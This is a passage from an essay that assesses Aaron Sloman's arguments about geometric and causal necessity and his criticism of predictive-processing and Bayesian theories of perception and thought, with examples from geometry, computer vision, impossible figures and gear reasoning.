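Sloman called pictures and maps "analogical", because relationships between their parts stand for relationships between the parts of what they represent. He contrasted them with "Fregean" representations, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, which combine symbols by applying functions to arguments, as in "the brother of (the wife of (Tom))". If someone moves a town on a map, its distance and direction from every other town change automatically, whereas in a list of sentences they would have to rewrite each one that mentions the town's position. Analogical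 representations could help a robot plan its movements, because small changes in a diagram tend to match small changes in the world.

This argument is about efficiency and doesn't show that logic can't reach the same conclusions. Sloman himself wrote that Fregean systems are more general. In a later paper, *Musings on the roles of logical and non-logical representations in intelligence*, he defended logic for its power and generality while extending his criticism of relying on it too much.

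His favourite ancient example is a method, known to Archimedes, of dividing an angle into three equal parts with a marked ruler. Draw a circle centred on the corner O of an acute angle, cutting its arms at A and B. Extend AO past O and out of the circle. Then take a ruler with two marks, C and D, exactly one radius apart, and slide it until its edge passes through B, D is on the extended line, and C is on the circle between B and D. The angle at D is a third of the original angle.

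For the proof, let the angle at D be *x*. CD and CO are both one radius long, so triangle COD also has an angle of *x* at O. The exterior angle of that triangle at C is therefore 2*x*. OC and OB are both radii too, so the angle at B in triangle OCB is also 2*x*. The original angle AOB is an exterior angle of triangle OBD, so it equals the sum of the angles at D and B, which is 3*x*.

Euclid's rules allow only a compass and an unmarked ruler, and Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that these are not enough to trisect every angle. Sloman points out that whoever first used the marked ruler did not derive it from Euclid's axioms, and must have extended them by thinking about space in some other way. But every step of the proof above is ordinary Euclidean reasoning. Only the idea of sliding a marked ruler is new, and people can rarely work out by logic which idea to try. Sloman goes too far when he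 writes that trisection is impossible in David Hilbert's formal version of geometry. Wantzel's result is about which tools can draw the angle, and doesn't rule out a formal proof that the marked ruler works.

A proof by Mary Pardoe, a former student of Sloman's, shows both the appeal and the danger of diagrams. An arrow starts along one side of a triangle, turns through the angle at one corner, slides to the next corner and turns again, then does the same at the last. It ends up on the side where it started but facing the other way, so the three angles add up to half a turn. Pardoe's pupils understood and remembered this better than the usual proof. It also explains why the angles have this sum, while a learner who had measured thousands of triangles could only have observed that they do.

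Sloman says this proof avoids Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, but it assumes that sliding the arrow along a side doesn't turn it. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator has angles that add up to more than half a turn, although one can move an arrow around it in the same way. Sloman requires the triangle to lie in a plane, but that rules out the problem only if "plane" already means a Euclidean plane. The diagram makes the theorem look certain without revealing this assumption. Formal axioms are useful because writing them forces people to state such assumptions.

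### Membranes and chemistry

If neither logic nor statistics explains how people discovered geometry, Sloman needs some other mechanism. In the 2018 paper he suggested changing the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. His version would replace the tape with a membrane that the machine could mark, stretch and rotate, then compare with its earlier state. He admitted it was unclear what to add so that the machine could detect that a change was necessary.

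Sloman (2020), in *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness*, conjectured that brains may use chemical computation below the level of whole neurons. Chemistry appealed to him because it combines continuous processes, such as molecules moving or twisting, with discrete ones, such as bonds forming. He also noted Alan Turing's 1950 remark that chemical phenomena in the nervous system are at least as important as electrical ones. But he said he knew of nobody who could explain how brains might use chemistry to prove the ancient theorems.

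The American Philosophical Association, in *Aaron Sloman Awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize* (2020), listed the view that the mind depends on the brain's particular biochemistry as one of Sloman's two main influences. The idea sounds less settled in his own writing. A reviewer of his 2020 paper welcomed the attention to chemistry but wished Sloman had drawn clearer implications for AI.

The 2020 paper asks how a brain can know that some loops on the surface of a ring doughnut can never be continuously deformed into others, when there are infinitely many deformations. Mathematicians have an answer that needs no special chemistry. They count how many times a loop goes round the tube and how many times round the central hole. Both counts are whole numbers, and a continuous deformation cannot make them jump from one value to another. So a loop that goes once round the tube can never become one that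 goes once round the hole.

A stretching membrane would not provide this argument by itself. Watching it deform a loop a thousand times without success would not prove success impossible, just as the tally of failed sweaters did not. Something would still have to recognise what stays the same in every case, and Sloman doesn't explain how chemistry would help with that.

### What an AI proof of 2026 changes

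In 2016 Sloman wrote that nothing in AI came close to enabling robots to replicate the ancient discoveries in geometry and topology (the study of properties that survive continuous deformation). In 2018 he made the stronger claim that neural networks that store information as weighted connections "cannot even express the idea of something being impossible".

That stronger claim was doubtful from the start, because weighted connections can carry out logic. A unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, computes "and" if it switches on only when the total exceeds 1.5. Similar units compute "or" and "not", and a network of them can test a statement under every combination of true and false and show that none makes it true. In 2020 Sloman himself said this kind of check is easy for a computer.

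How a system learned does not determine what it can prove. A student who has seen hundreds of similar problems may choose each step of a proof on a hunch, and the proof is still valid if the steps follow from one another.

AI has since produced such a proof in geometry. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

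Erdős's conjecture sets a limit on how fast the number of such pairs can grow as points are added, so no finite list of examples could refute it, and the model had to prove something about infinitely many cases. The claim that machines trained on data cannot prove what must or cannot be so can no longer be defended.

The original argument about evidence still holds. The mathematicians who verified the result checked the proof, rather than relying on how often the model had been right about similar questions. The training data helped the model find the proof but do not justify the conclusion.

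Sloman could also reply that the model learned from centuries of human mathematics. He did ask how people made the original discoveries without teachers, and a machine trained on Euclid doesn't explain that. A machine that learned only by watching and handling objects, and then arrived at geometry by itself, would be a much better test. But this challenge is narrower than the one he made in 2016 and 2018, when he often treated the lack of any machine that could make such discoveries as evidence against statistical learning itself.

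It remains open whether such machines grasp everyday spatial necessity as a child does. Proving theorems in words and symbols doesn't settle this, since a system might do that well and still misjudge how a sleeve or a shoelace will move. One correct answer to a familiar puzzle wouldn't settle it either. Sloman asks, for instance, whether a triangle and a circle can share exactly seven boundary points. They cannot, because each of the triangle's three sides meets the circle at most twice, but a machine could give that answer without being able to use a picture.

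Another of his problems would make a better test, because a small change to it reverses part of the answer. Suppose the top corner of a triangle moves away from the base along a line that crosses the base between its two ends. The angle at that corner keeps shrinking. If the line instead crosses an extension of the base, and the corner starts close to that extension, the angle first grows and then shrinks. A system that understood the problem should notice this difference in a drawing it had never seen. Sloman gave the easier version to at least 40 people, most of them not mathematicians, and all of them got it right. Many could not say why the answer had to be true, so it would be unfair to fail a machine only for being unable to explain its answer.

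## Sloman's criticism of Bayesian and predictive theories of perception and thought

In 2013 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article defending predictive processing, along with commentaries by other researchers. Sloman's was one of the most hostile. Some of his complaints follow from his two arguments about possibility and necessity, but others don't depend on either argument.

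### Clark's proposal

In *Whatever next?* (2013), the philosopher Andy Clark set out the view that brains are essentially prediction machines. On this view, the brain has a generative model with many levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below it, and the lowest predicts signals from the senses. When a prediction is wrong, the error passes upwards and the higher levels revise their predictions.

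Suppose someone walks into a dim room and sees a dark shape on a chair. If the best guess is a cat, the brain predicts ears and a curved back. When more light shows a sleeve, which a cat doesn't explain, the guess changes to a coat. As in Bayes's rule, the choice between the guesses depends on the prior and likelihood of each.

Clark extends the idea to attention and action. Attending to something means giving more weight to errors in the signals from it. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts how the arm will feel as it moves, then removes the error by moving the arm. The theory's main attraction is that, if it is right, one principle explains much of what scientists have usually explained separately.

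### Thinking without present input

In *What else can brains do?*, a reply to Clark limited to about 1,000 words, Sloman (2013) warned that he would be "brief and dogmatic". His main objection is that Clark treats all thinking as on-line control, the moment-to-moment steering of behaviour using sensory input. But people also compose piano pieces while lying with their eyes shut, go over conversations from last week, and look for flaws in philosophical arguments. When they choose between a holiday spent practising French and one spent making music, they mostly ignore the details of what they will see and feel.

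Clark has a good answer for some of these cases. A brain that can predict its own input can presumably also run its model without any input, and Clark used this to explain imagination in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). This would cover daydreaming about a journey between planets, another of Sloman's examples. It works less well for the flawed argument, because noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises is not a mismatch between an expected sensation and an actual one. A defender could still call it a prediction error, but would then need to explain how the brain detects errors of this kind.

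Sloman also objects that many predictions don't need Bayesian inference. If ten people have eight chairs, two more chairs will ensure seats for everyone. Probabilities are useful for considering whether a chair might break or an eleventh person might turn up, but they would supplement arithmetic that nobody learned by seating people. Some predictions are not about anything the senses could detect, such as the prediction that a particular way of trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem will fail.

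Even for on-line control, he thinks prediction is less important than Clark suggests. A person walking through a gap can head for the middle and keep correcting course as the edges get closer. This needs only a rule such as "if the left edge is too near, move right". But the corrections have to come in time. If the eyes and brain take a tenth of a second to react, a ball travelling at 40 metres per second has moved four metres before any correction starts, so a batter has to anticipate where it will be. Sloman claims only that continuous correction reduces the need for prediction, which seems right.

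Sloman's example from robotics is less helpful to him. In simultaneous localisation and mapping, a robot maps a building while working out its own position on the map. He says such a map does more than link inputs to outputs, because it describes a lasting environment and the robot can use it for new purposes. But the standard methods for making these maps are Bayesian. They keep a probability for each possible position and revise it as new measurements come in. The example therefore supports his view that minds need lasting descriptions of the world, but also shows that probability is a good way to build them.

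Clark had compared the brain to a black box that directly "knows" only how its own states change. To Sloman this sounds like concept empiricism, the theory that all concepts come from experience, which he thinks Kant refuted. This criticism is a little unfair, since the higher levels of Clark's model can represent causes that nobody senses. But Clark still has to explain where those levels get their concepts. This is the earlier problem of where a Bayesian model gets its hypotheses, and calling the brain a prediction machine does not solve it.

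Sloman accepts that perception combines influences from the senses and from existing knowledge, and he mentions that his former student David Hogg used predictions in three dimensions to help a computer track a person walking. He grants that Clark's theory explains much, but does not think it is "worth taking seriously as a complete model". He ends by saying that the theory "unifies only the phenomena its proponents attend to".

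In *Are We Predictive Engines?*, his reply to all the commentators, Clark described his proposal as a mechanism for core forms of processing in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and asked readers to keep it separate from larger questions about how living things organise adaptive behaviour. This deals with Sloman's complaint that predictive processing doesn't explain how termites build their mounds, since termites have no cortex, but not with planning and proving, which in humans depend heavily on the cortex. Limiting the theory to the cortex also makes it harder to see how it could be the basis for the "unified science of mind and action" that Clark had hoped for.

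### Seeing as interpretation

Sloman's own outline of how vision works starts from a large store of model fragments, which are pieces of knowledge about how things look, fit together and move. Most are dormant at any moment. In this account, a new scene rapidly activates many fragments at once, each a possible interpretation of some part of it. The fragments then limit one another through constraint propagation, in which settling one part of a problem rules out options for the parts connected to it. Those that survive combine into a percept with several layers, from edges and surfaces up to objects and processes.

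He compares this with parsing, which means working out the grammar of a sentence. In "The old man the boats", most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase about one man, which leaves the sentence without a verb. The sentence is grammatical only if "man" is a verb meaning "crew" and "the old" means old people. Readers can reach this interpretation by fitting the words together, without having predicted any of them.

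David Huffman and Sloman's friend Max Clowes independently worked out a well-known example from computer vision in 1971. It concerns line drawings of solid objects with flat faces, in which exactly three faces meet at each corner. Each line must be one of four things: an edge that sticks out, an edge that folds in, or the boundary of an object that hides what is behind it, with the object on one side of the line or the other. A drawing of a cube that shows three faces has nine lines, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, ways to label them. Very few make sense, because a real corner allows only certain combinations. Where three lines meet in the shape of an arrow, only three of the 64 combinations are possible. The psychologist Russ Dewey explains that an arrow can be an inner or an outer corner but not both, so deciding which it is helps a computer interpret other parts of the scene.

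Suppose that the cube hangs in the air, so the six lines around the outside are all boundaries. Three of the corners on the outline are arrows, each with its two arms on the outline and its shaft pointing inwards. If the arms are boundaries, the shaft can only be an edge that sticks out. The three shafts are the inner lines of the drawing, and they meet in the middle, where three edges that stick out can form a corner. The computer has now interpreted the whole drawing without using probabilities.

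In the 1970s Sloman and his colleagues built a program called Popeye that did something similar at several levels at once. It searched messy pictures of overlapping capital letters made of dots for lines, bars, letters and a word. It could sometimes identify the word before identifying every letter. For example, if the first, second and last letters of a four-letter word are clearly E, X and T, EXIT is almost the only candidate, so the program can look for an I in the third place.

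A Bayesian would say that Popeye was using the word as a prior. In the slides for *Understanding the functions of animal vision*, Sloman replies that probabilities help with noise, poor resolution and hidden surfaces, but that researchers must first decide what a system should represent when nothing is uncertain. He compares adding probabilities too soon to building a repair kit for an engine before designing the engine.

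The comparison is unfair because uncertainty can arise even when nothing has gone wrong. A sharp drawing of a cube could also depict nine pieces of wire or a flat pattern of three diamonds. The labelling method rules out these interpretations by assuming solid objects from the start. A visual system that allowed them would need some way to favour the cube, and a prior is one way.

Constraint propagation and Bayesian inference are also closer than Sloman suggests. In belief propagation, a common Bayesian method, each part of a network sends its neighbours messages about how probable their options are. If the designer gives every impossible combination a probability of zero and tracks only which options are above zero, this becomes a form of constraint propagation. Sloman is right that "Constraint propagation need not use Bayesian inference", but a Bayesian can adopt his constraints and then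 use probabilities to choose among the options that remain.

### Impossible figures

In 1934 the Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew nine cubes in a triangle. Each cube looks solid and correctly placed beside its neighbours, but the whole arrangement cannot exist. Sloman uses drawings like this to argue that seeing cannot consist of building one consistent model of a scene, since people still see the cubes even though no consistent model is possible.

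The three sides of the triangle appear to run at right angles to one another in space. Starting from one corner, the viewer goes three cubes in one direction, three in a second and three in a third, and seems to arrive back at the start. This is impossible, just as someone who walks three steps east and three steps north, then climbs three rungs of a ladder, cannot end up where they began. The drawing hides the gap by showing the cubes from an angle at which the start and end would line up.

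Labelling the lines does not expose the problem, because each cube passes as an ordinary cube partly hidden by another. A system that checked only neighbouring parts would accept the whole drawing, which is roughly what people do at first glance. People have to follow the directions all the way round to see that the arrangement is impossible. They can also see that removing a corner cube would fix it, leaving a chain of eight that somebody could build.

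This is strong evidence against the idea that people see by constructing a complete three-dimensional model, but weaker evidence against Bayesian theories. A model that assigns probabilities only to whole scenes that could exist has no hypothesis that matches what people see here. But a model that estimates small regions separately, and never fully reconciles the estimates, could produce the same result, a scene whose parts each make sense but can't all fit together.

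In 2007 Sarah Shuwairi, Marc Albert and Scott Johnson showed four-month-old infants pictures of a cube made of bars, and of a similar cube in which a bar at the back crossed in front of one at the front. The infants looked longer at the impossible cube, so they could evidently tell the two apart and must have picked up something about depth from a flat picture. The result doesn't show that they knew such a cube could not exist, since infants also look longer at things that are just unusual.

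*Meschers* (2025), by Ana Dodik and colleagues, describes a way for computers to store impossible objects that supports operations such as smoothing a surface or changing the lighting. Ordinary graphics software gives each point a position in three dimensions, which an impossible object cannot have. Their method instead stores where each point appears in the picture and how much nearer or farther it is than its neighbours. These differences in depth do not have to add up to zero around a loop, so the object can be consistent everywhere locally and still be impossible as a whole. This shows that Sloman's idea of a percept made of local relationships is workable, although people designed the method, and storing an impossible object is different from recognising that it is impossible.

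### Two ways of understanding causes

Sloman and Jackie Chappell, a biologist at Birmingham who studies how animals think, apply the same idea to causes in *Evolution of two ways of understanding causation* (2007). They call knowledge of causes "Humean" if it consists of correlations, and "Kantian" if it comes from working out what a structure must do.

Their main example is a pair of gear wheels attached to a closed box. If the wheels don't touch, nobody can tell by looking whether turning one will turn the other, because that depends on what is inside the box. A child can find out by experimenting, and might discover that the direction in which the second wheel turns depends on the position of a lever. This knowledge is Humean, and a Bayesian network can represent it as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with numbers for how probable each effect is given its causes.

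Now suppose the wheels are in plain view and their teeth mesh. As a tooth on one wheel moves down, it meets a tooth on the other and pushes it down too. The teeth meet to the right of one axle and to the left of the other, so the wheels must turn in opposite directions. Someone who understands this can also work out new cases. If three wheels all mesh with one another in a ring and the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise. But the third also meshes with the first, and meshed wheels cannot both turn clockwise, so none of them can turn. A record of how often one pair of wheels turned in opposite directions doesn't contain this result.

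The reasoning about the gears assumes that the wheels are rigid, that one tooth cannot pass through another and that the axles stay in place. Sloman and Chappell point out that wheels made of putty would behave differently. People have to learn such facts about materials, at least some of them by handling things. The conclusion is therefore necessary only if the assumptions hold, and those assumptions rest partly on experience. The slipper example similarly depends on the slipper having a sole.

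Sloman and Chappell accept that learners pick up rough statistics. They suggest that most animals have only the Humean kind of knowledge, and that humans and perhaps a few other species have both kinds. They say that science typically starts with correlations and later finds the structure behind them. Their example of a child in transition is a 19-month-old boy with toy trucks that join by a hook and a ring. He tried to join two rings, failed, and banged the trucks together in anger. Within a few weeks he could use the hook, but nobody saw how he learned.

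Sloman and Chappell are less fair to Bayesian networks. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added a "do" operator to these networks, which represents someone intervening to set a variable's value. Sloman and Chappell argue that intervening only speeds up learning and gives no stronger evidence than watching. But a falling barometer is regularly followed by a storm, and someone who only watches may conclude that the fall causes the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand separates it from the air pressure that normally moves it, and no storm follows. They would answer that a passing animal could knock the needle down instead. Watching that would be just as good, but only if the observer knows that the animal's arrival had nothing to do with the weather. Pearl's operator makes this condition explicit, and with it a network represents more than the correlations that Hume had in mind.

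### A physics engine with probabilities

Sloman and Chappell describe Kantian reasoning as partly like running a simulation. Six years later, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum built a Bayesian model that runs simulations, in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013). Their model is probably the best answer to the charge that Bayesian theories leave out structure.

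They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which works somewhat like the software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. The model runs a simulation from a rough estimate of where each object is. It repeats this a few times with slightly different positions, because people cannot see exactly where everything is. The share of runs in which an event happens gives its probability.

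In one experiment, people looked at 60 virtual towers of ten blocks and judged whether each would fall. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. The correlation was only 0.64 for a version given the blocks' exact positions, so including uncertainty about the positions improved the match. The uncertainty also explained why people often wrongly expect stable but carefully balanced towers to fall. The same engine could handle further experiments in which people judged which way a tower would fall, allowed for blocks of different weights, and said which colour of block would be more likely to land on the floor if someone bumped the table.

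The model is clearly Kantian in part, because it uses a tower's structure to predict what the tower will do, even when the tower is new to it. This refutes any claim that a Bayesian model of causes must be a set of correlations between events, and it shows that a model can use both structure and probability.

The physics engine does not show how people recognise necessity. If it simulated two meshed gears with slightly uncertain positions, they would turn in opposite directions in every run, but a hundred such runs would establish only how often this happens, not that it must happen. The gears turn this way because the engine's rules stop solid objects passing through each other, and the engine applies these rules without reasoning about them. It would need a further ability to work out that the result holds for any two rigid wheels that mesh. Sloman and Chappell seem to have this in mind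 when they say that Kantian simulation does not need precise details and is more like following a proof in geometry. However, they do not say how to build it, whereas the physics engine exists and makes predictions that researchers can check.

### Other critics and defenders

Bayesian theorists often distinguish what the mind computes from how it does so, a distinction made famous by the neuroscientist David Marr. Michael Spratling used it in the commentary printed directly after Sloman's, where he complained that Clark had presented one possible implementation of predictive coding as the theory. If Bayes's rule only describes which conclusions people reach, then it doesn't matter that people are bad at calculating with probabilities, or that some brain process looks like constraint propagation. This reading of the rule protects Bayesian models from several of Sloman's objections, but it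 also makes them less informative about how the mind works.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love had already made this their main complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They argued that many Bayesian models show what an ideal reasoner would conclude but explain little about how people represent the problem or reach the answer. They wanted researchers to combine the mathematics with theories of mechanism. Sloman also wants mechanisms, but he would object even to a detailed one if it only handled probabilities.

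Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected on different grounds in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013). They argued that researchers tend to report tasks on which people look close to optimal, and to choose different assumptions for each task to make the model fit. They pointed out that people do well with towers of blocks but make systematic mistakes about weights on a balance beam. Noah Goodman and colleagues defended the models and their assumptions in a 2015 reply. More experiments could settle much of this dispute but not Sloman's objection, because a model could match people's judgments on every task and still not explain how anyone knows that three gears meshed in a ring cannot turn.

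In *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025), Madhur Mangalam argues that the theory can accommodate almost any result, a complaint close to that of Marcus and Davis. Michael Rescorla is much more favourable in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025). He thinks the success of these models in areas such as perception, movement and navigation is a reason to believe that the mind carries out something close to Bayesian inference there. Sloman's objections are weakest in these areas, because people have to act on noisy and incomplete signals. His case is better for the mathematical and structural reasoning he first wanted to explain, since a good Bayesian model of how someone judges the distance to a cup does little to explain how they know that ten chairs will seat ten people.
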